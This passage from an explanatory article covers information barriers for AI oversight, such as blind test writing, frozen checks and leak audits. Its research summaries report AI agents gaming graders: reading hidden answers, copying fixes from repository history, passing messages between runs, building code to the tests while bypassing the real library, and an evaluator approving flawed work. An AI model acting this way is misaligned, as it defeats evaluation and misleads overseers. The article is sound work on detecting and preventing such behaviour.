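The writer of a blind check may also know too little. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured how much this depends on the specification. One model wrote small Python programs from short requests that left out many edge cases. A second model then wrote tests without working from the program. It received either the same short request, with instructions to test edge cases and invalid inputs, or the request and a full list of rules.

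Tests written from only the short request wrongly failed 33% of the correct programs, while tests written with the rules failed none. Without the rules, the tester had to guess what should happen in unusual cases, so telling it to test more of them also gave it more chances to guess wrong. Eight sets of tests written without the rules, even when combined, found far fewer faults than one set written with them.

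The format of the rules mattered little. A tester given the rules as a plain paragraph caught 27 of 30 faulty programs, and one that wrote a test for each item on a checklist caught all 30. A tester that planned its cases first but had no rules caught 2. It isn't surprising that a tester does better with more of the relevant information. Haeri and Ghelichi also wrote most of the tasks and rules themselves, but the gap was even larger on six tasks whose edge cases came from published standards. On those tasks, tests written with the rules caught every fault, and tests written without them caught 32%.

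This suggests giving a struggling blind tester a better specification first. The experiment doesn't show whether seeing the code would also have helped, because no tester saw it. Writing a full list of rules also takes work, and somebody has to know what the rules should be. If nobody has thought about coupons, even a longer version of the shop's rule may not mention them.

### Tests from real software requirements

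Real projects rarely have complete lists of rules. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Req2Test-Bench, a benchmark built from eight open-source projects. The projects' developers had described each required behavior in ordinary language, as a starting situation, an action and an expected outcome, and had written a test for it. The benchmark pairs 5,086 such requirements with their tests, and the experiments used 2,051 of them.

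An AI agent received a requirement, the names and parameters of the main functions involved, and a copy of the project with the relevant code replaced by placeholders. It then wrote a test without being able to run the code it was testing. The researchers ran the finished test on the original project and on mutants, which are copies with small deliberate faults. They counted a test as complete if it passed on the original project and caught every mutant that the developers' own test caught.

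The configuration that passed most often, OpenAI's Codex agent with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, wrote a passing test for 82.8% of the tasks but a complete one for only 33.8%, so about two in five of its passing tests were complete. The standard is strict because a complete test must catch every mutant that the developers' test catches. The average passing test caught 91% of them. Even when the researchers lowered the requirement to 95%, the success rate was only 53.9%.

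Of the incomplete tests, 78% ran the altered line in at least one of the mutants they missed but didn't check enough of the result to catch the fault. To find out why, Qi and colleagues examined 200 incomplete tests, 40 from each of five configurations. A language model did part of the sorting, and the researchers checked its work by hand. Depending on the configuration, they traced 90% to 99% of the cases to something the requirement left unstated.

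Requirements often left out the starting situation. In a library for Word documents, a requirement might call for a document with certain styles without saying where to get one. The developers had loaded a sample file that contained many other details, while agents often built a minimal document. Tests that opened a sample file were complete 82% of the time, compared with 25% for tests that built the document.

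In other cases the requirements stated only part of the expected result. Those for one blockchain library named a few fields of a server's response, but the developers' tests compared the whole response. Agents wrote 320 passing tests for these requirements, and only 9 were complete. A shop test has the same weakness if it checks that an order of 50 ships free but not that the customer's total is still right.

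The hidden code was not the main reason for these gaps. In 120 of the 200 cases, the missing information was in files the agent could read, such as sample documents. In most of the others, it appeared only in the developers' tests, which the benchmark also hides. When a researcher rewrote some requirements to state in plain language what the developers' tests set up or checked, the number of complete tests from one configuration rose from 2 to 14 out of 17 for the blockchain library and from 25 to 36 out of 60 for the document library. The researcher knew what those tests contained, so a rewrite by someone who didn't would probably help less.

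The researchers also repeated every task with all the project's working code hidden, instead of only the code for the behavior under test. The table shows the five configurations in which the model reasoned at length.

| Agent and model | Passing: relevant code hidden | Passing: all code hidden | Complete: relevant code hidden | Complete: all code hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.8% | 75.4% | 33.8% | 33.7% |
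| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80.9% | 78.4% | 35.9% | 34.8% |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 80.5% | 73.7% | 34.4% | 30.7% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Sol | 73.5% | 65.3% | 31.3% | 29.1% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Luna | 66.2% | 57.1% | 28.3% | 27.8% |

Hiding the rest of the code made agents write fewer working tests, but it barely changed the number of complete tests. Agents mainly used the surrounding code to see how to call the project's functions. For Codex with DeepSeek, calls that the function rejected caused 13% of failed attempts when the agent could read the surrounding code and 34% when it couldn't. The comparison doesn't measure how much is lost in total by writing tests blind, because no agent saw the code for the behavior it was testing.

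### Expected results from business requirements

A model can get the expected result wrong even when the requirement contains the right information. Ma and Eisty gave five models plain-language requirements for ten real bugs in a Java library, and compared the models' expected results with their own reference, written from the same requirements. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with the reference on 89% of the test cases on average and with the actual program on 86%. Four of the five models agreed more with the reference than with the program, but the differences were no more than about three percentage points.

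In this pilot study, hiding the program from the models didn't make them good at working out what it should do, even though the requirements they were given may have been unusually helpful. The researchers wrote those requirements after seeing how the developers had fixed each bug. Results depended heavily on the bug. All five models were perfect on a question about time zones, but none did well on a rule for choosing a number format by counting digits.

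### Where to test and what to expect

A tester has to decide which inputs to try and what result to expect from each. The tester can properly use the code to choose inputs, such as by looking at the comparison with 50 in the shop's program. Someone who knows where such programs often break can look for other weak points, such as rounding or an empty order. The code can also show how to call a function and what kind of input it accepts.

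The expected result should come from the specification, because the tester doesn't yet know whether the code is correct. When Nogueira and colleagues built the tests for their study of shared failures, they chose the inputs separately from the expected outputs. A model generated inputs from each problem's description, and human-written programs supplied the expected outputs. The researchers then measured which lines of those programs the tests ran, and added inputs to cover the lines they missed. They could use programs to supply the expected outputs because reliable solutions already existed. For the shop's program, someone has to work out the charge from the rule and can still get it wrong, as models often did when Hamidi and colleagues had them rewrite expected results without the code.

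Inputs chosen from the code can miss cases the code leaves out, such as coupons, so some inputs should come from the rule and from knowledge of how shops work. The person who passes on the inputs also shouldn't say what the program does with them. "Try an order of exactly 50" doesn't reveal the program's answer, but "try an order of 50, the largest that still pays for shipping" does.

Reading the code can also reveal a question that nobody thought to ask, much as graders discover new criteria by reading answers. Suppose a program compares the total with 50 before it subtracts the coupon, but the shop's rule doesn't say which step comes first. A tester who reads the code may notice this gap, while a blind tester might never think of coupons. It would be a mistake to treat the program's behavior as the rule, but the tester can ask the owner, "Does an order of 55 with a coupon for 10 ship free?",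 without mentioning what the program does. The owner's answer becomes part of the specification, and a blind tester can use it.

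## Building information barriers into AI oversight

An *information barrier* is a rule, enforced by the system, about what each participant may see and when. When the participants are AI models, the system can enforce the rule by controlling what text enters each model's context and which files it can open. Telling a tester not to look at the program is a much weaker barrier than giving the tester a folder that doesn't contain it.

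The design below combines safeguards from software testing, preregistration and forensic science, and has five roles.

| Role | May see | Must not see | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification writer | The owner's request and answers to questions | Any candidate | First, and again if the rule turns out to be unclear |
| Check writer | The specification and the interface (function names, inputs and outputs) | The program, the plan for it, the solver's session | Before the system reveals the candidate |
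| Solver | The specification, the interface and any practice tests | The frozen checks and their expected results | Any time after the specification is ready |
| Judge | The frozen checks, the specification and the candidate | The solver's name and reasoning | After the freeze |
| Adjudicator | The specification, a disputed input and the two rival results | Which result came from the program | After a disagreement |

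One model can fill several roles in separate contexts, but it may make the same misreading in each. For software, the judge can be an ordinary program that runs the tests. A language model usually judges open-ended work, and it can do so without knowing who wrote what. For instance, in *SGHA*, Gharat and Komiyama (2026) compared two systems that propose research problems. They froze the proposals before having five AI judges score them with the systems' names masked.

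### The shipping program, step by step

The shop ships orders of 50 or more for free, charges 5 to ship all others, and is about to introduce coupons. The specification writer first looks for ambiguities by having two fresh sessions separately work out the shipping charge for a list of sample orders. Both answer 5 for an order of 20 and 0 for an order of 80, but they disagree about goods worth 55 with a coupon for 10. The specification writer asks the owner, and the rule becomes "Shipping is free if the total after discounts is 50 or more, and costs 5 otherwise."

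The check writer now receives this rule and the interface, a function called `shipping` that takes the value of the goods and of any coupon and returns the charge. The check writer drafts four tests and notes which part of the rule supports each expected result. Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, similarly tells an AI test writer not to write a test unless it can cite the clause that requires the behavior.

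The system then freezes the tests by storing a copy that no participant can edit, together with the time and a *hash*, a short string calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single expected charge from 0 to 5 would change the hash. The hash doesn't show when somebody wrote the tests, so the time has to come from a clock the participants don't control. The system should also record what was in the check writer's context at that time. The solver shouldn't see the hash, because these four tests have few plausible versions and it could hash each one until it found a match.

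Before anyone reveals the candidate, the system runs the tests on programs with planted faults and on correct programs written by people or models who haven't seen the tests.

| Test | Correct program | Ships free only over 50 | Ignores the coupon | Always charges 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods 20, expects 5 | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Goods 50, expects 0 | passes | fails | passes | fails |
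| Goods 80, expects 0 | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Goods 55, coupon 10, expects 5 | passes | passes | fails | passes |

The suite catches all three faulty programs, but it would miss the first without the test for 50 and the second without the test for the coupon. If a test fails a supposedly correct program, someone checks both against the rule, since either could be wrong. The check writer can still correct a test at this stage without fitting it to the candidate, because nobody on this side of the barrier has seen it. The system then freezes the corrected version.

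The candidate is the faulty program that gives free shipping only on orders over 50, so it passes three of the four tests. Someone who reads the program also notices that it charges shipping on an empty order. The owner says an empty order should produce an error, and the check writer adds a test for this. The report labels this test and counts it separately, as a study would do with a departure from its preregistered plan. It states that the candidate passed three of the four frozen tests and failed the one added later.

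Suppose the solver insists that 5 is the right charge for an order of 50. The adjudicator receives the rule, the order, and the charges 0 and 5 in random order, without being told which came from the test. If either side submits an argument, somebody first removes phrases such as "my program". The adjudicator can choose 0, choose 5, or send the question back to the owner if the rule doesn't settle it. The adjudicator shouldn't assume the test is right, because Huang and colleagues found that between a fifth and a third of blind tests were wrong. If the adjudicator rejects a test, the system stores a corrected version under a new hash and reports the score on both versions.

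### How information gets through

Separate sessions don't guarantee a working barrier, because information can also travel through the files and tools around them.

| Leak | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared files | The check writer's folder contains the program | Copy only the permitted files into each session's workspace |
| Repository history | Somebody deleted the program, but an earlier version remains | Export the files without their history |
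| Function names | The interface calls the function `free_over_50` | Agree on neutral names before anyone writes code |
| Conversation memory | A saved note says "free shipping above 50" | Turn memory off and read any notes passed between sessions |
| Execution feedback | An error message says "expected 0, got 5" | Remove expected and actual values from messages that cross the barrier |
| Repeated pass/fail results | The solver keeps changing the program until it passes | Limit the number of attempts and hold some tests back |

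*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which AI agents obtained information that their graders meant to keep from them. One model found the answer in the computer's memory, where the scoring program had already calculated it. Another copied the official fix from the repository's history. In OpenAI's internal evaluations, agents used a shared software server to leave messages for later runs, so starting each run afresh didn't isolate the runs from one another.

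A new session may also start with more than its first prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a project file called CLAUDE.md at the start of every conversation, according to Anthropic's guide, so a note in that file about the program would also reach the check writer.

A single pass/fail result carries at most one bit of information, but that can be enough to reveal a program's output. A check writer who learns that the test expecting 0 on an order of 50 has failed can work out that the program charges 5, since the rule allows only two charges. Ten results can distinguish as many as 1,024 different programs.

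### What existing systems hide

*OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) hides the solver's conversation, reasoning and code from the check writer, but not the solver's output. The system writes instructions and scripts, called skills, that help an agent do a task whose real tests the system can't see. A separate *verifier* session writes substitute tests, and the system revises the skills until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts. In the shop example, the verifier wouldn't see the condition "more than 50" but would see a charge of 5 on an order of 50. The system instructs the verifier not to copy such results, but to recalculate them or take them from reference material that the system looked up separately.

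On 84 tasks, the verifier passed 80.5% of the work that succeeded on the real tests and 58% of the work that failed them. The likelihood ratio of a pass was about 1.4, so a pass raised the probability of success only from 49% to 57%. About half of the false passes were near misses that met most of the real tests. In a sample of 15 tasks, another model judged that the verifier's tests covered 89% of the purposes of the real ones. The verifier's tests apparently had the right targets but often checked the format of an output when they needed to check the values.

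The verifier was still useful for improving the skills. On a social-reasoning benchmark, adding it to a version that already looked up outside information raised the average score from 80.6% to 82.7%. Allowing up to ten rounds of revision instead of three lowered the score to 78.0%, which Yan and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the verifier's tests. They didn't try a verifier that could read the solver's code, so their results don't show how much hiding the code helped. They also report that a single pass/fail result from the real tests can reach the verifier when the system asks it for deeper tests, a small leak that keeps the process from being completely independent of those tests.

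Rehan's system (unrelated to the TDAD tool that gave coding agents test-driven instructions) has barriers in both directions. It builds customer-service agents and similar assistants by revising their prompts. One session writes tests from the specification alone. Another revises the prompt until it passes the visible tests, 40% to 70% of the total. The remaining tests are stored where the second session can't open them, and they run in a separate environment after it finishes. All the sessions use the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Rehan warns against combining the roles in one continuous session.

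In 24 trials on four specifications, the second session produced a prompt that passed every visible test in 11 of 12 attempts at the original specifications and 7 of 12 at revised ones. The successful prompts passed 97% of the hidden tests for the original specifications but 78% for the revised ones. The prompts may have fitted the visible tests too closely, but the lower figure could also reflect the hidden tests, which contained more reworded requests and boundary cases and may have included some errors. The same test writer produced both the visible and hidden tests, so the hidden tests could repeat any misreading of the specification.

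Two of the five failures on revised specifications occurred because the tests contradicted each other. This can happen when a specification is worded ambiguously. For example, if it doesn't say which requests count as ambiguous, one test may require the assistant to ask what "top customers" means while another requires an immediate answer. Rehan therefore lets the specification's author add examples that settle such cases before testing begins.

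After the prompt was finished, Rehan also had a session, which had never seen the tests, write faulty versions of it, such as one that skipped identity checks. The visible tests caught most of these. But for an assistant that handles technical emergencies, in both successful runs on the original specification, they missed a fault that stopped the assistant from looking up the written procedure. Trying the checks on planted wrong answers can reveal a gap like this before it lets a real mistake through.

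Houlamy and colleagues' SplitBench hides a coding benchmark's answers from the agent being tested. The agent works in one environment, and its program runs in another that contains the test inputs but not the expected results. A grader outside both compares the program's output with the answers. In the shop example, the program would receive an order of 50 in the second environment and return 5, and the grader would compare that with the expected answer, 0. A program that took over the second environment could report "all tests passed", but the grader would ignore that report.

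The researchers used AI agents to convert 180 of 202 tasks from two existing benchmarks to this design, at a median cost of about $10 each. SplitBench and the original graders agreed on 98.7% of 1,374 attempts. The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 try to pass the converted tasks without solving them. Of 307 completed attempts, 64 passed, but none through a flaw in SplitBench. Forty-seven exploited weak tests that came with the original tasks. For example, one task asked for the number of tokens in a dataset, but its test only checked that the right number appeared somewhere in the agent's file, so Claude wrote a file containing every number below ten million.

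Mistakes in the conversions caused two other passes. In a chess task, the conversion removed the answer from the agent's environment but left it in a comment in the grading code, which the attacker was allowed to read. An AI reviewer had approved this conversion. Houlamy and colleagues recommend that a person review every conversion unless the benchmark has gone through a similar campaign of attacks.

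SplitBench can keep a solver from reading or altering the expected results, but it doesn't ensure they are correct. If a check writer had copied the incorrect 5 from the shop's program, SplitBench would protect that value too.

### Hiding the checks from the solver

A solver who can see the checks may fit the program to them, just as a check writer may be influenced by a program they have already seen. For example, a solver who knows which four orders the tests use could write a program that looks up the charge for those four and returns 5 for everything else. It would pass the tests but wrongly charge shipping on an order of 60.

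Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, found a subtler version of this. They asked coding agents to rebuild an interactive data table in a different web framework, as a library of reusable components. The 222 tests of the table's behavior ran on a demonstration page, because the table has to appear on a page to be tested. In 12 of 18 runs, agents could run the tests but saw only each test's name and whether it passed. In the other six, they had no access to the tests.

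The researchers also checked four parts of each library, such as sorting and column resizing, to see whether the demonstration page used them. In the table below, "bypassed" means the page did the work of at least one part itself while the library's version was unused or missing.

| | Runs | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs with a bypassed library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent never ran the tests | 7 | 148–189 | 0 |
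| Agent ran the tests | 11 | 221–222 | 7 |

The first row includes one agent that had access to the tests but didn't run them. One of the agents with a nearly perfect score delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in all five runs in which it used the tests, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in two of six. In two of those five GPT-5.5 runs, the agent had been told to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".

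To confirm the bypasses, Ma and colleagues replaced parts of the libraries with code that did nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change to a library that Claude had connected properly made 12 of the 29 fail.

Hiding the tests also had a drawback, since the agents that never ran them left out between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviors. Giving the solver some tests and hiding others, as Rehan does, would have helped with missing behaviors. But it wouldn't have exposed the bypasses if all the tests ran on the same demonstration page. Exposing those takes a different check, such as disabling the library to see whether anything breaks.

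The experiment showed that an agent can tailor its work to a test suite without reading the test code, guided only by the tests' names and results. Before writing any code, one Claude agent planned to "make sure every story matches the test names exactly" (a story is one of the demonstration page's examples). The experiment covered one task and two models, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

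### Guidance from AI companies

Anthropic's Claude Code guide recommends having a reviewer with a fresh context check finished work, seeing the changes and the criteria but not the reasoning behind the changes. The guide also suggests using one session to write tests and another to write code that passes them. It warns that a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, so it recommends telling the reviewer to report only problems that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

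Other guidance is about defining "done" before the work begins. OpenAI advises people who use its coding agent, Codex, to state the goal, the context, the constraints and what must be true before the task is complete. In an engineering article on long-running coding agents, Anthropic describes a more elaborate arrangement, in which an agent that builds software and another that evaluates it agree on a written contract before each stage. The contract for one stage of a video-game editor listed 27 criteria.

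The contract fixes the criteria before the code exists, but the agent that will write the code also drafts the contract. If that agent has already misread "50 or more" as "over 50", its draft may repeat the mistake, and the evaluator has to catch it. In the design above, the check writer would draft the criteria from the specification, and the builder could then object to any that were unclear or impossible.

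Separating the evaluator from the builder didn't make the evaluator strict. In early runs, Anthropic's evaluator found real problems, then produced reasons to approve the work anyway. The developer had to read its logs and revise its instructions several times to correct this. The evaluator's judgments therefore depend partly on one person's taste, though others can inspect the written instructions.

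Reviewers can also see too little. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that OpenAI's code reviewer did much better with access to the whole repository than with only the changes. In an example from an Anthropic course, a page requested fresh data every time it appeared on screen, although the approved plan required it to reuse stored data because another system could handle only 50 requests a second. Only a reviewer who had read the plan as well as the changes would recognize the mistake.

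This advice is compatible with a barrier if the plan is part of the specification. The reviewer can learn what the program must do from a plan approved before the work began. Notes the solver wrote while programming are more likely to explain why the program does something else, so the reviewer can usually do without them.

### Rules for safety-critical software

Industries where software faults can kill people have long required some independence between developers and checkers. DO-178C, the main standard for certifying aircraft software, grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. Developers must meet 30 of level A's 71 objectives "with independence", but only 5 of level C's 62.

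Under DO-178C, verification is independent when someone other than the item's developer, or in some cases a tool, does the checking. For example, the person who writes tests from the detailed requirements shouldn't be the one who wrote the corresponding code. This doesn't stop the tester from reading the code. To guard against copied results, the standard also requires testers to derive their tests from the requirements. They then measure which code the tests ran. Code that no test ran may indicate a missing test, a missing requirement or code that shouldn't be there.

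IEEE 1012, a general standard for verifying systems and software, describes technical, managerial and financial independence. Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence means that a separate organization chooses what to examine and can report its findings without the developers' permission. Financial independence means that the developers don't control the checkers' budget.

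A fresh context achieves only part of this. If the session that wrote the program also starts the reviewer, writes its instructions and receives its findings, that session controls what the reviewer examines and what happens to the results. The managerial requirement suggests that a person or a fixed program should start the review and keep the findings. The Anthropic course similarly recommends requiring a person to approve each change, because GitHub can count a bot's approval toward the required number.

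### Auditing a barrier

A barrier that seems well designed may still leak information, so its operators need a way to measure leaks. The simplest way is to search the logs. Yan and colleagues searched their logs of the agents' activity for references to the hidden test files and found none. An auditor can also plant a marker, such as an odd but harmless phrase in the program's comments, and look for it in the checks. Rehan uses markers this way to detect whether an assistant reveals private data. Neither method would detect a check writer who had learned the program's threshold and simply used it.

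A *swap audit* can detect that. It applies the earlier comparison between a candidate's score on its own checks and its score on checks written for other candidates. If $S_{ij}$ is the score of candidate $i$ on the checks written for candidate $j$, and there are $n$ candidates for the task, the gap is

$$G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i S_{ii}-\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}S_{ij}$$

If the barrier works, $G$ should average zero over many tasks. If candidates instead average 0.84 on their own checks and 0.71 on the others, the gap is 0.13, and the earlier limit implies that at least $2\times0.13^2$, or about 0.03 nats, of information passed between candidate and check. The auditor can repeat the audit on ordinary work without knowing which candidates are right.

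The auditor should treat each task as one observation, because the scores within a task are related. If the gap varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.4, then 100 tasks give a standard error of 0.04. That is small enough to detect a gap of 0.13 but not one of 0.03.

The audit has to measure the gap twice, once with the frozen checks and once with the checks the judge finally applied. If the gap appears only the second time, somebody probably removed or rewrote checks after seeing the candidate answer. A gap of zero doesn't rule out mistakes that the solver and the check writer share, or effects of seeing the answer that cancel each other out.

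A second audit measures whether checks miss more faults when their writer has seen the candidate answer. It repeats Konstantinou and colleagues' comparison, using the auditor's own models and programs with known faults. Suppose the audit gives the following results for 200 faults.

| | Exposed tests catch it | Exposed tests miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Blind tests catch it | 30 | 25 |
| Blind tests miss it | 5 | 140 |

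The blind tests catch 55 faults and the exposed tests catch 35. The evidence for a difference comes from the 30 faults that only one set catches, of which the blind tests catch 25 and the exposed tests 5. If exposure made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 audits. The auditor should also count false alarms, and the faults should include mistakes that models really make.

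### What the barriers cost

Rehan's whole process typically cost $2 to $3 and took 30 to 60 minutes for each version of a specification. Yan and colleagues' system used about 1.1 million tokens and took more than two hours per task, including the final evaluation. Anthropic's system of planner, builder and evaluator cost over 20 times as much as a single agent on the video-game editor, but mostly because the project was more ambitious and the work went through repeated rounds, so that figure doesn't measure the cost of a barrier.

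A rough calculation can help decide when to hide the program. Suppose 10% of programs contain a fault as hard to expose as those in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, where blind tests caught 25% of faults and exposed tests caught 14%. Hiding the program would then catch 11 more faults in every 1,000 programs. If hiding it adds $3 to the cost of each program, each extra fault caught costs about $270, plus the time people spend on false alarms. That is a small expense for a payment system but a large one for a script that somebody will run once.

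The simplest useful barrier needs only one extra session. A fresh session receives the specification and the interface, then writes the tests without seeing the program. Somebody compares each failing test with the specification instead of deleting it. This guards against both copying and selection. For a small change that is easy to undo, the hash, the planted faults and the adjudicator would add little. Anthropic's guide similarly advises skipping the plan when a developer could describe the change in one sentence.

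Stronger barriers make sense when mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to notice, and when the solver gets many attempts. A model in training may try the same task thousands of times and be rewarded for each pass, so even a small leak or a loose test can shape what it learns. How much checking is needed also depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic moved its evaluator from the end of each stage to the end of the whole project, and found it worth its cost only on tasks the builder couldn't do reliably alone.

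None of these trials compares the same process with and without a complete set of barriers. Rehan's comes closest, since it combines tests written from the specification, hidden tests and planted faults. But it never removes these safeguards one at a time, has no test writer who sees the prompt under test, and uses no adjudicator. A fuller trial would start with candidates whose faults are known, then remove one barrier at a time and measure false passes, false alarms and cost.

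Such a trial would need about 900 faulty candidates per version of the process to detect a fall in false passes from 20% to 15%, if each version judged different candidates. Giving every version the same candidates would reduce that number.
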